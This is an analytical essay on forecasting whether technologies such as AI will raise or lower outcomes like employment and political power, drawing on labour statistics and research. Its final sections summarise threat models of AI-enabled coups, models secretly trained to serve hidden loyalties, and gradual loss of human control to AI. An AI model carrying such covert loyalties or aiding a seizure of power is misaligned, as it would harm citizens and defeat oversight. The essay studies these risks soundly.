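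The last class is the worst of the three because it is tiny, covers a century instead of a decade or two, and consists of industries Bessen studied to explain why their employment had risen and then fallen. Forecasters can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by choosing a class before they look up its outcomes and by reporting results for several classes. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that statistical tools can reduce the problem when somebody makes many predictions at once but can't solve it for a single case. Such tools could therefore help an agency projecting hundreds of occupations, but not someone forecasting whether AI will concentrate political power.

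### Inside and outside views

Psychologists distinguish the inside view, which builds a forecast from the details of the case, from the outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2013) gives the example of a team writing a school curriculum. Daniel Kahneman, a member of the team, recalled that everyone expected to finish within about two and a half years, but the work took eight. The team's curriculum expert had made his estimate without thinking of how similar projects had gone. When he was then asked about them, he said that none had taken less than seven years and that about 40 per cent had never finished.

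In *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg describes his procedure for applying the outside view to large building projects. Planners move their estimate towards the average result of comparable projects, then widen its range to match the range of those results. The equivalent for a directional forecast is to lower an overconfident 95 per cent towards the base rate.

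*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* concludes that the outside view is usually more accurate than the inside view when people apply both with equal skill, although it can miss outcomes that have no precedent. It also claims that the outside view helps most with projects that use unfamiliar technology, even though comparable cases are harder to find. This claim is plausible for costs and delays, since most large projects exceed their budgets and schedules, but less convincing for the direction of a societal effect, since past cases have gone both ways.

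People also use the term "outside view" loosely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who writes about AI, complained in *Taboo "Outside View"*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, that it had come to cover trends, expert opinion and the feeling that a prediction sounds too strange. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. In his account, a true reference class needs a good number of closely similar cases, and anything less is an analogy.

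A detailed causal argument may deserve more weight than a crude average, but detail alone isn't enough. It deserves more confidence if it covers the effects that run against its conclusion and has predicted results its author didn't already know. Leontief and Duchin's detailed model of office automation left out the extra demand from cheaper office work. Pinsonneault and Kraemer's account of middle managers was more impressive because it later fit new data.

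Kokotajlo's own record shows that someone can understand a technology well and still misjudge its effects. In 2021 he published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, his predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate" but those about its social effects were mostly wrong in direction, as he later conceded. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with him about AI's future, and his essay is only one example, but Wise found the same pattern in much older forecasts.

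### Is AI a new kind of case?

If AI comes to do most of the things people can do, looms and telephones may be a poor guide to its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor instead put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect it to transform society over decades, because firms and institutions have to change before they can make full use of it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. AI has improved a great deal since then, especially in mathematics and programming, but their argument depends on how quickly people change the way they work. Because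 the argument is about speed, AI could still slowly push an outcome in either direction even if they are right.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, objects that workers could move to mental work when machines took over physical work, but will have nowhere to go if machines take over mental work too. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) notes that fears about writing, printing and the calculator all proved exaggerated, which is a reason for caution about the latest alarm but doesn't prove it false. It argues that those tools mostly stored or passed on the results of thinking, whereas AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps, can do the reasoning itself.

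Calculators replaced a kind of reasoning before AI did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls claims that AI is fundamentally unlike all earlier technology "difficult to sustain", because machines that plan, adapt and learn from feedback have a long history. AI differs mainly in breadth, since developers can use one trained model for many purposes and connect it to many tools.

Breadth matters because it can weaken the indirect effects that reversed earlier forecasts. In the consultancy example, software took over most of the drafting, and the extra demand for reports created more checking for people to do. If software also does the checking, extra reports create no work for people. As people do less of the work on each unit, output has to grow more to keep their total hours steady. It has to double if they do half the work and rise tenfold if they do a tenth. A tenfold rise is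 large, but American use of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold in the nineteenth century. The objection is therefore very strong for complete replacement, where no increase in output is enough. It is much weaker for AI that leaves people part of the job, and there the past is still a useful guide.

There is no need to decide outright whether AI belongs with earlier technologies. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it does, in which case the base rate for a fall is 40 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance that it doesn't, in which case a fall is 90 per cent likely. The starting probability is then

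0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 90% = 55%

If the economist who is right 60 per cent of the time forecasts a fall, this rises to 65 per cent. If the analyst gives the two possibilities equal weight, the final figure is 74 per cent. Nobody has measured the 90 per cent or the weights, but writing them down shows how much a confident forecast depends on the belief that AI is different.

Technical knowledge doesn't settle the weights either. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disputes over whether advanced AI will transform society depend largely on beliefs about history, such as whether technological progress always accelerates. That belief dates back to at least 1909, when the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

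Some people who reject comparisons with looms compare AI with nuclear weapons instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes several differences, including that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the early work on nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are also a single case, so they can't supply a base rate. They can still show that something is possible, as when the physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt.

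### When good arguments point both ways

Doubt about the direction of an effect can become an excuse for doing nothing. Philosophers call an extreme form of this doubt cluelessness, where someone has no idea which of two actions will have better consequences overall. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes a harmless kind from a troubling one.

Helping an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, which affects when couples conceive and therefore which children they have. One of those children's descendants might become a dictator. Such effects don't cancel out in practice. Ten thousand independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, typically leave a net effect about 100 times as large as any one of them. But walking past her could also lead to a dictator, and Greaves argues that since there is no reason to think either story more likely,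 they shouldn't affect the decision.

The troubling kind of uncertainty arises when there are real arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving people bednets to prevent malaria. This saves children's lives, but it also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population does lasting good and that it does harm. It would be wrong to call the odds even just because the argument is unresolved.

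Forecasts about technology often have plausible arguments on both sides. Before 1910, someone could reasonably have argued either that the telephone would scatter cities or that it would concentrate them. Greaves explores the idea that in such cases people should hold a range of probabilities instead of one. If the probability p that a forecast has the right direction ranges from 40 to 70 per cent, the expected effect, given by the formula (2p − 1), ranges from −20 to +40 per cent of its full size. Acting on the forecast is then better than not acting at the top of the range, but worse at the bottom.

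One rule for such cases, maximality, permits any option unless another option is better across the whole range. In the example, it permits both acting and not acting. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that this rule, together with the huge and obscure indirect effects of our actions, undermines many rankings of the best ways to do good.

None of this favours doing nothing, because leaving a technology alone also has uncertain effects and maximality gives that choice no special status. Greaves considers all the consequences of an action for the rest of time. Forecasting one outcome by a fixed date is much easier. Someone could have good evidence that a technology will make cities larger by 2040 without knowing whether that will be good for humanity.

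### Collingridge's dilemma

Governments often have to decide about a technology before they know its effects. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee smog or the problem of lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see these problems, too many other things depended on the car.

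*Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that people normally know little about a technology's effects early on, because those effects appear only as people use it on a large scale. Collingridge concluded that better forecasting could not solve the dilemma. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct easily and cheaply.

Croy objects that this advice depends on forecasting too. Flexibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. But Croy also thinks Collingridge exaggerated our ignorance, since people can usually predict at least some of a technology's effects. The history of the car supports him on this point, because Wells had forecast the spread of cities in 1901.

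Genus and Stirling suggest in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that experience of similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes. The record of directional forecasts is experience of that kind. If such forecasts fail between a fifth and a half of the time, it is worth giving something up to be able to change course, even for someone with no idea how this forecast might fail. Collingridge's other suggestions included keeping several technologies in use, and Genus and Stirling note that many small installations leave more options open than a few large ones.

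The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment written for policymakers, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may act too late. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends acting on the best available evidence, stating the uncertainties, monitoring the results and revising the rules. This approach works better for harms that build up slowly than for those that arrive suddenly or can't be reversed.

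### How to forecast a direction

A city that wants to know whether driverless cars will increase traffic should start by naming an outcome and a date, such as miles driven per resident in 2035, compared with the figure expected without driverless cars. The outcome must be both clear and important. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when machines will match human intelligence, because the answer depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95 per cent chance of this by 2040, but a machine could pass the exams without being able to replace a professional.

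The next step is to list the effects that push each way. Driverless taxis could carry several passengers who would otherwise have driven alone. But people might travel further if they could sleep or work on the way, and cars would run empty between trips. These effects fit into one equation:

miles driven by cars = miles travelled by people ÷ average number of people per car

where the average counts an empty car as zero. If people travel 20 per cent further and the average rises from 1.5 to 1.8, the two changes cancel. If empty running lowers the average to 1.25, traffic rises by 44 per cent. The forecaster can now say what would change the direction. If people travel 20 per cent further, traffic will rise unless the average number of people per car passes 1.8.

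The answer also depends on policy. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests predicting separate futures for a technology with and without regulation, as one way out of Collingridge's dilemma. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the city will charge for empty miles. If traffic has a 35 per cent chance of rising with the charge and an 80 per cent chance without it, the overall chance is

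0.3 × 35% + 0.7 × 80% = 66.5%

The two separate figures are more useful to the city than the combined one, because the city decides whether to introduce the charge.

Early evidence can then change the forecast. Suppose the first driverless taxis spend much of their time empty, and this is three times as likely if traffic is going to rise as if it is going to fall. The probability of a rise would go from about 67 to 86 per cent. The city should not rely too heavily on the first results, since early users are often unusual, as California's first telecommuters were.

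Finally, the city can look for measures that help in either case. Suppose a new bridge would gain the city £10 million if traffic rises and lose it £8 million if traffic falls, while repairing the old bridge would gain £4 million if traffic rises and £2 million if it falls. The repair is the better choice unless the chance of a rise is above 62.5 per cent. At two in three, the new bridge is worth £4 million on average and the repair £3.3 million, so a measure that helps in either case isn't always the best one. But if the city can repair the old bridge now and still build the new one later, it can wait for the first few years of traffic figures before deciding.

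## Will AI reduce employment?

The dispute over AI and jobs is a good test of this procedure because forecasters disagree about the direction of the effect, and the dates for some forecasts have already passed. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and that American unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent. Unemployment was below 5 per cent at the end of 2025, and a rise to 10 per cent would put roughly 9 million more Americans out of work.

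In January 2025 the World Economic Forum forecast that the world would gain 170 million jobs and lose 92 million by 2030. *What Bank Tellers and Radiologists Can Tell Us about Our Job Security* (2026), published by CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, attributes this net gain of 78 million to AI and related technologies. But the Forum's total also includes the effects of ageing populations, economic growth and the switch to clean energy. For AI and information processing alone, the Forum expected 11 million new jobs and 9 million losses, close to no net change.

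Many economists take a position between these. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would take over only about 5 per cent of the tasks in the American economy within ten years. Economists at Goldman Sachs expect modest and temporary effects, according to CCIA. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), argues that AI could replace some workers and increase demand for others, and that nobody can yet determine the net effect.

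These forecasters could all be partly right, because total employment, the hiring of beginners, jobs in a single occupation, pay and labour's share of income can move in different directions. Suppose a new tool doubles productivity in the chair workshop where labour is half the cost. If the elasticity of demand is 3, hours of work rise by 19 per cent, but labour's share of the cost falls from a half to a third, as it would at any elasticity.

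### Forecasts that have come due

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Those ten years have passed, and radiologists are in short supply. The Mayo Clinic had about 260 of them in 2016 and now has more than 400, according to CCIA. National figures also show strong demand. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in radiology that year. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015, or about 9 per cent more after inflation.

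Hinton's advice was bad, since a student who followed it would have missed a well-paid job in a profession short of staff. Whether he got the sign wrong is less clear, because older populations need more scans and hospitals might have hired even more radiologists without AI. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, thought only about image analysis and got the timing wrong. He now expects radiologists to work with AI. His jobs forecast was wrong about size and timing, but the direction of AI's effect on radiologists' employment so far is "undecidable".

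Writers who called translation a threatened occupation may have been right about the sign of machine translation's effect on jobs, although the rapid growth in the number of American translators up to 2018 seemed to refute them. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more with parts where they used it less. They estimated that, without machine translation, the country would have added about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in early 2024, 36 per cent of the translators who replied said they had already lost work to generative AI, though people who had lost work may have been more likely to reply.

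For programmers, the answer depends on their age and job title. In July 2023 Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, forecast that most outsourced programmers in India would lose their jobs within two years. That didn't happen, and the trade body Nasscom reported that India's technology industry was still adding jobs in the year to March 2025. In the United States, *The Washington Post* found in official figures that the number of computer programmers had fallen by more than a quarter in two years, while the number of software developers, who design programs as well as write them, had barely changed.

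Canadian figures show a similar split by age. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) tracks employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2025. According to Redim's summary of the study, coding jobs grew overall, but most of the gains went to people aged 30 to 49, while the number of coders under 30 stagnated. More recently, the trend may have worsened across the industry. *Avec l’essor de l’intelligence artificielle générative, l’investissement numérique tire davantage la croissance* (2026), from Insee, the French statistics office, reports falling employment in computer services in France and the United States.

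In 2026 Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, worried that the year's graduates might face their highest unemployment in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this against the main American household survey for June to August. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. A survey of this kind could still have failed to detect a small rise.

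Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so it is too early for a verdict.

### American payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) has the most detailed evidence on young workers. It uses records from ADP, which runs other firms' payrolls, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, as rated by GPT-4, and divides them into fifths.

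Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths. In the other three it grew by about 10 per cent. The headline figure compares the two:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs, but it had not fallen by 19 per cent. Some of the gap may come from young people taking less exposed jobs instead, which lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. Employment of the whole age group fell by only 2 per cent. However, the gap is widening, up from 15 per cent in July 2025 by the same measure.

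Older workers had no comparable gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 per cent. Total employment rose by 6 per cent across the sample, and by 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth.

These findings are compatible because the affected group is small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole difference of 21 percentage points, it would have reduced total employment by no more than

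21% × 0.57 × 0.10 = 1.2%

A national total can easily hide an effect of that size, so it is unsurprising that Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI and employment in October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). In late November, Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) suggested that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

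The payroll records support that reading. Young people in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before, but firms hired fewer young people into them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from Anthropic on what people ask its model, Claude, to do. Employment of the youngest workers fell most in jobs where people used AI to carry out tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where people used it to help with their own work, especially for experienced workers.

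Base pay hardly changed in exposed jobs compared with others. Bonuses and shares, which the records don't include, may have changed more. A European Central Bank analysis of the United States, summarised in thenote.app's *AI and the US labour market*, likewise found a growing gap in employment between occupations at high and low risk of replacement but no gap in wages. Employers rarely cut pay in the short run, so these findings are weak evidence of how wages will change over a decade.

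### France and Canada

In France the gap in hiring looks as large, but the effect on the number of people employed is much harder to see. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, examined permanent contracts among people aged 21 to 29. By March 2026, hiring was 28 per cent lower than in November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 per cent lower in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. Employers were making about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year in the most exposed occupations, which include translation and journalism.

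Departures fell too, by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least. Suppose a firm in an exposed field has 100 young employees, and each year 30 leave and it hires 30. If hiring falls by 28 per cent and departures by 23 per cent, it hires 21.6 people and loses 23.1, so its young workforce shrinks by only 1.5 a year, even though people looking for a first job have 28 per cent fewer openings. The small net change would explain why Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

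It also makes the cause harder to identify. Firms may be hiring less because AI does the work, and their employees may be staying in their jobs because there are fewer to move to. But if employees are staying for some other reason, firms have fewer vacancies to fill, and hiring would fall even without AI.

Statistics Canada found even less sign of an effect. Its study, published in late October 2026, used labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from 2006 to August 2026. It found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Between 2022 and 2026, the hiring rate among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 18 per cent, from 4 to 3.3 per cent, in jobs with little exposure to AI. It fell by only 6 per cent, from 3.2 to 3 per cent, in jobs where AI could more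 easily replace people.

The Canadian and American results differ partly because the samples cover different workers. The Canadian group includes teenagers in shops and restaurants, whose prospects probably depend more on immigration and consumer spending than on AI, while the American sample leans towards large firms and occupations exposed to AI. Tahsin Mehdi, who worked on the Canadian study, said that AI's effects are hard to separate from those of other forces, including American tariffs and sharp changes in immigration. If these forces hit less exposed jobs harder, they could hide an effect of AI on more exposed ones.

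Even within Canada, the results depend on the measure used. Researchers at the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people from exposed occupations had become less likely to find work, relative to those from less exposed ones. The Logic reports that the gap between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, while the rates at which people left or lost jobs stayed about equal. Both results could be right, because Statistics Canada's hiring rates start from 2022 and cover more than the unemployed. The Bank of Canada's comparison also spans the pandemic, which makes it more likely that causes other than AI contributed.

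### Other causes of the gap

Besides AI, the obvious explanations are the pandemic, interest rates, education and remote work. Technology firms hired heavily in 2020 and 2021 and then cut back. In Canada, the hiring rate for coding jobs rose above 5 per cent in those years, then fell to 2.5 per cent by 2022 and 1.9 per cent by 2026, so most of the drop came before ChatGPT.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same kind of boom among young Americans. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. Thirteen points of that fall reversed the boom, which was over by late 2022. The other 17 or so are harder to explain as a return to normal. Interest rates also explain little of the remaining fall, since allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to rates barely changed the estimate. Leaving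 out computer occupations made almost no difference either.

In the most exposed occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but by only 9 after the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. If AI mainly replaces what people learn from textbooks, this adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 is the better estimate. But if students learned less during the pandemic, 9 is closer to the truth.

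Researchers disagree about how much of AI's apparent effect on junior employment is due to remote work. Junior employees are harder to train at a distance, so firms that went remote might prefer experienced staff whether or not they use AI. Lambert and Schindler, using online career profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce this with payroll records and could not. But Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work. The two explanations are hard to separate because jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) makes this point about the French figures.

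The American gap may also be smaller than payroll records suggest. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but about 2 in a large Census Bureau survey, with a margin of error that includes zero.

Evidence from individual firms makes AI a more likely cause but can't settle the question. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) used online CVs and job advertisements to study 285,000 firms. AI World reports that junior hiring slowed sharply from early 2023 at firms that were recruiting people to integrate AI, while senior employment there kept growing. But these firms may differ from others in many ways, and some may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do. According to CCIA, the research firm Forrester documented companies that laid people off because of AI and later rehired, so some of the job losses AI caused were temporary.

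AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States, perhaps by about half the headline gap. In France, it more likely than not contributed to lower hiring. The Canadian evidence is too contradictory to show whether AI raised or lowered hiring.

### The case that AI will create work

AI raises employment in a field if it makes the product cheaper, customers buy a lot more of it, and people still do a large part of the work. Software is a promising candidate, because many small firms would like programs they can't afford. Customer service is a poor candidate, because hardly anyone would call a helpline more often if calls became cheaper to answer.

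In a study that CCIA cites, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of more than 5,000 customer service agents by 15 per cent on average. If labour were the only cost and customers got the whole saving, agents would have 11 per cent less work with a price elasticity of demand of 0.2. In a field with an elasticity of 1.5, the same improvement would create 7 per cent more work.

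The effect on employment also depends on how many of a job's tasks AI can do. Research from MIT's Sloan School, again cited by CCIA, found that when AI could do most of a role's tasks, employment in that role fell by about 14 per cent within a firm, but when AI could do only some of them, employment often rose. This fits the experience of radiologists, who also advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs without eliminating the jobs themselves.

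*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026), a study of 41 countries, separates two effects of AI adoption on a firm's demand for workers. Higher productivity can increase demand for all its workers, while changes in the tasks left for people can increase demand for one kind of worker and reduce it for another. A firm could therefore employ more people in total but fewer juniors.

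Firms that use AI often grow faster. The Banque de France (2026) found that heavier users in euro-area manufacturing and services expected faster employment growth. But growing firms have more money to spend on AI, and they may take customers from rivals, who then cut jobs. When some 7,000 French firms were asked directly about AI, in a survey that Genre and Parpais describe, they expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

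The historical record also favours this side, since forecasts of mass unemployment from machinery have failed for two centuries.

### The case that AI will take the new work too

Employment stayed high despite earlier machines partly because growth created new kinds of work. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940. Machines could rarely do this new work at first, so it went to people. AI may be able to do much of the new work created in future from the start, because developers can apply one general model to a new task as soon as somebody can describe it.

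AI would not have to do all the new work to change the direction. In hours,

change in people's work = new work × (1 − share done by AI) − old work lost

Suppose AI removes 100 hours of old work, and the growth it brings creates 120 hours of new work. If people do all the new work, they gain 20 hours. Because this surplus is small, people lose work overall if AI does more than a sixth of the new work. If AI does half, they lose 40 hours.

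Some economists reply that people would keep their jobs even if AI could do everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still leaves the typing to the secretary, because her time is worth more in court. In the same way, if computers and electricity are scarce, their owners will use them for the most valuable tasks and leave the rest to people.

This argument gives more reason to expect jobs to survive than to expect wages to hold up. If AI can check the documents a person checks in an hour for £4, few employers will pay a person more than that for the same result. Wages would hold up only if AI stayed expensive, the law required a person, or customers preferred one. If wages fell, people might choose not to work for what was on offer, so employment could fall even though everyone could find a job.

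A better objection is that new work is hard for AI because it is new. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of experienced workers had grown faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. People usually learn new tasks this way before anyone writes manuals for them. If AI always takes a few years to catch up, people could keep moving to newer tasks. Much then depends on whether new tasks appear faster than AI learns them, and no study has yet measured either rate well enough to tell.

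### Directions and confidence

The table gives rough judgements of AI's net effect in rich countries, compared with what would have happened without it. None is above 80 per cent, the highest confidence that the record of past directional forecasts supports.

| Outcome | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level hiring in exposed office jobs | Lower, 80% | Lower, 65% |
| Jobs for translators | Lower, 75% | Lower, 75% |
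| Jobs for programmers and software developers | Lower, 55% | Lower, 60% |
| Jobs for radiologists | No clear direction | Lower, 60% |
| Total employment | Lower, 55% | Lower, 55 to 60% |
| Average pay after inflation | Higher, 55% | No clear direction |
| Labour's share of income | Lower, 65% | Lower, 70% |

The forecast for entry-level hiring is the most certain because AI already seems to be reducing it in the United States and the gap is still growing. The forecast for 2040 is less certain because firms that stop training beginners eventually run short of experienced staff.

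For total employment in 2040, the answer turns on the new work. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI lowers employment if people keep most of the new work, and an 85 per cent chance if they don't. If both situations are equally likely, the overall chance is

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 85% = 57.5%

Someone who thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that AI takes most of the new work would put the chance of a fall in employment at 46.5 per cent and forecast a rise. Two people can therefore agree about everything that has happened so far and still disagree about whether employment will rise or fall, and neither has grounds for much confidence. A fall as large as the one Amodei described is much less likely than a fall of any size. By June 2026, a year into his forecast, employment of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI had dropped by 11 per cent, not 50, and employment of older workers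 had not fallen.

Labour's share of income is easier to predict than the number of jobs, because replacing people with machines tends to lower labour's share even where demand is elastic. In the past, new work for people has mainly offset this effect. American workers' share of business income fell to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But it was above 60 per cent around 2000, and most of the decline came before generative AI, so the forecast that AI will lower labour's share rests more on theory than on recent data.

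Employment among experienced workers is the figure most likely to change these estimates. People aged 35 to 49 greatly outnumber those aged 22 to 25, and their employment in exposed jobs was still growing until June 2026. If it began to fall while employment in other jobs grew, as happened to younger workers after 2022, a fall in total employment would become much more likely.

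## Will AI concentrate power?

If AI moves income from workers to the owners of machines, it may move power in the same direction. Even Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was worried in August 2026 about a few powerful players controlling AI, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. Others point out that AI prices are falling quickly and that anyone can download a model only a few months behind the best. People who expect concentration are mostly thinking about who owns the most capable AI, while people who expect dispersal are thinking about who can use a good one. Neither ownership nor access determines who can force others to obey, which matters most for liberty.

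### The cost of computing power

Companies need specialised chips to do the enormous number of calculations that go into building a leading AI model, and more chips to run it for customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that companies owned about 80 per cent of the AI supercomputing power it tracked, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The United States had about three-quarters of the total and China 15 per cent.

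Competing with the leading AI developers takes access to advanced chips as well as money. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and export controls keep those machines out of China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

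*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a country or company could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one, for example by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation while it still has the influence to do so. But high costs also make a company vulnerable, because one that spends $40 billion a year on computing needs a great many customers, who can go to its rivals. An industry of five or six giants is highly concentrated, but none of them can dictate terms alone. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), on the computer scientist Andy Konwinski's website, argues that "good intentions are not a governance system" and that a company controlling access to the best AI can still come to see itself as that AI's governor.

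### Rulers who need fewer people

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers held back from using force, enough members got into the building to vote against martial law, and it ended within hours. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection, because a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with machines no longer depends on people who might refuse.

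Suppose a coup succeeds only if 20 commanders all obey, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that they all obey is

0.9²⁰ = 12%

Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If obedient machines replace 15 of the commanders, it rises to 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Real commanders watch one another, so their choices aren't independent, but refusal does matter. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half of them failed.

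Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties. Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve them covertly, and armies and ministries might then adopt it without knowing about the hidden loyalty. A small group might also keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, break into computers or design weapons. The group could come from an AI company as easily as from a government.

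Much depends on how people build these systems. A military AI that reliably refused illegal orders would be a better safeguard than a conscript who is afraid of his officers. Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on such rules in advance. An automated army would also need engineers, chip suppliers and power stations, so its commander would still depend on other people, though fewer of them. No country has yet replaced most of its soldiers or police, so this argument rests on reasoning about incentives, with almost no direct evidence.

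### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. Personal income tax and social security contributions supply about half of rich countries' tax revenue, and most of that comes from wages. If AI did most of the work, citizens would still have votes, but a government would lose less by ignoring them.

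Competition could drive this change even if nobody wanted it. A company that leaves decisions to people may lose business to one that automates them, and armies face the same pressure. Kulveit and colleagues cite a similar account by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell of "a gradual handing-over of control from humans to AI systems". The owners of AI would probably gain power at first, but eventually they might not control the systems either.

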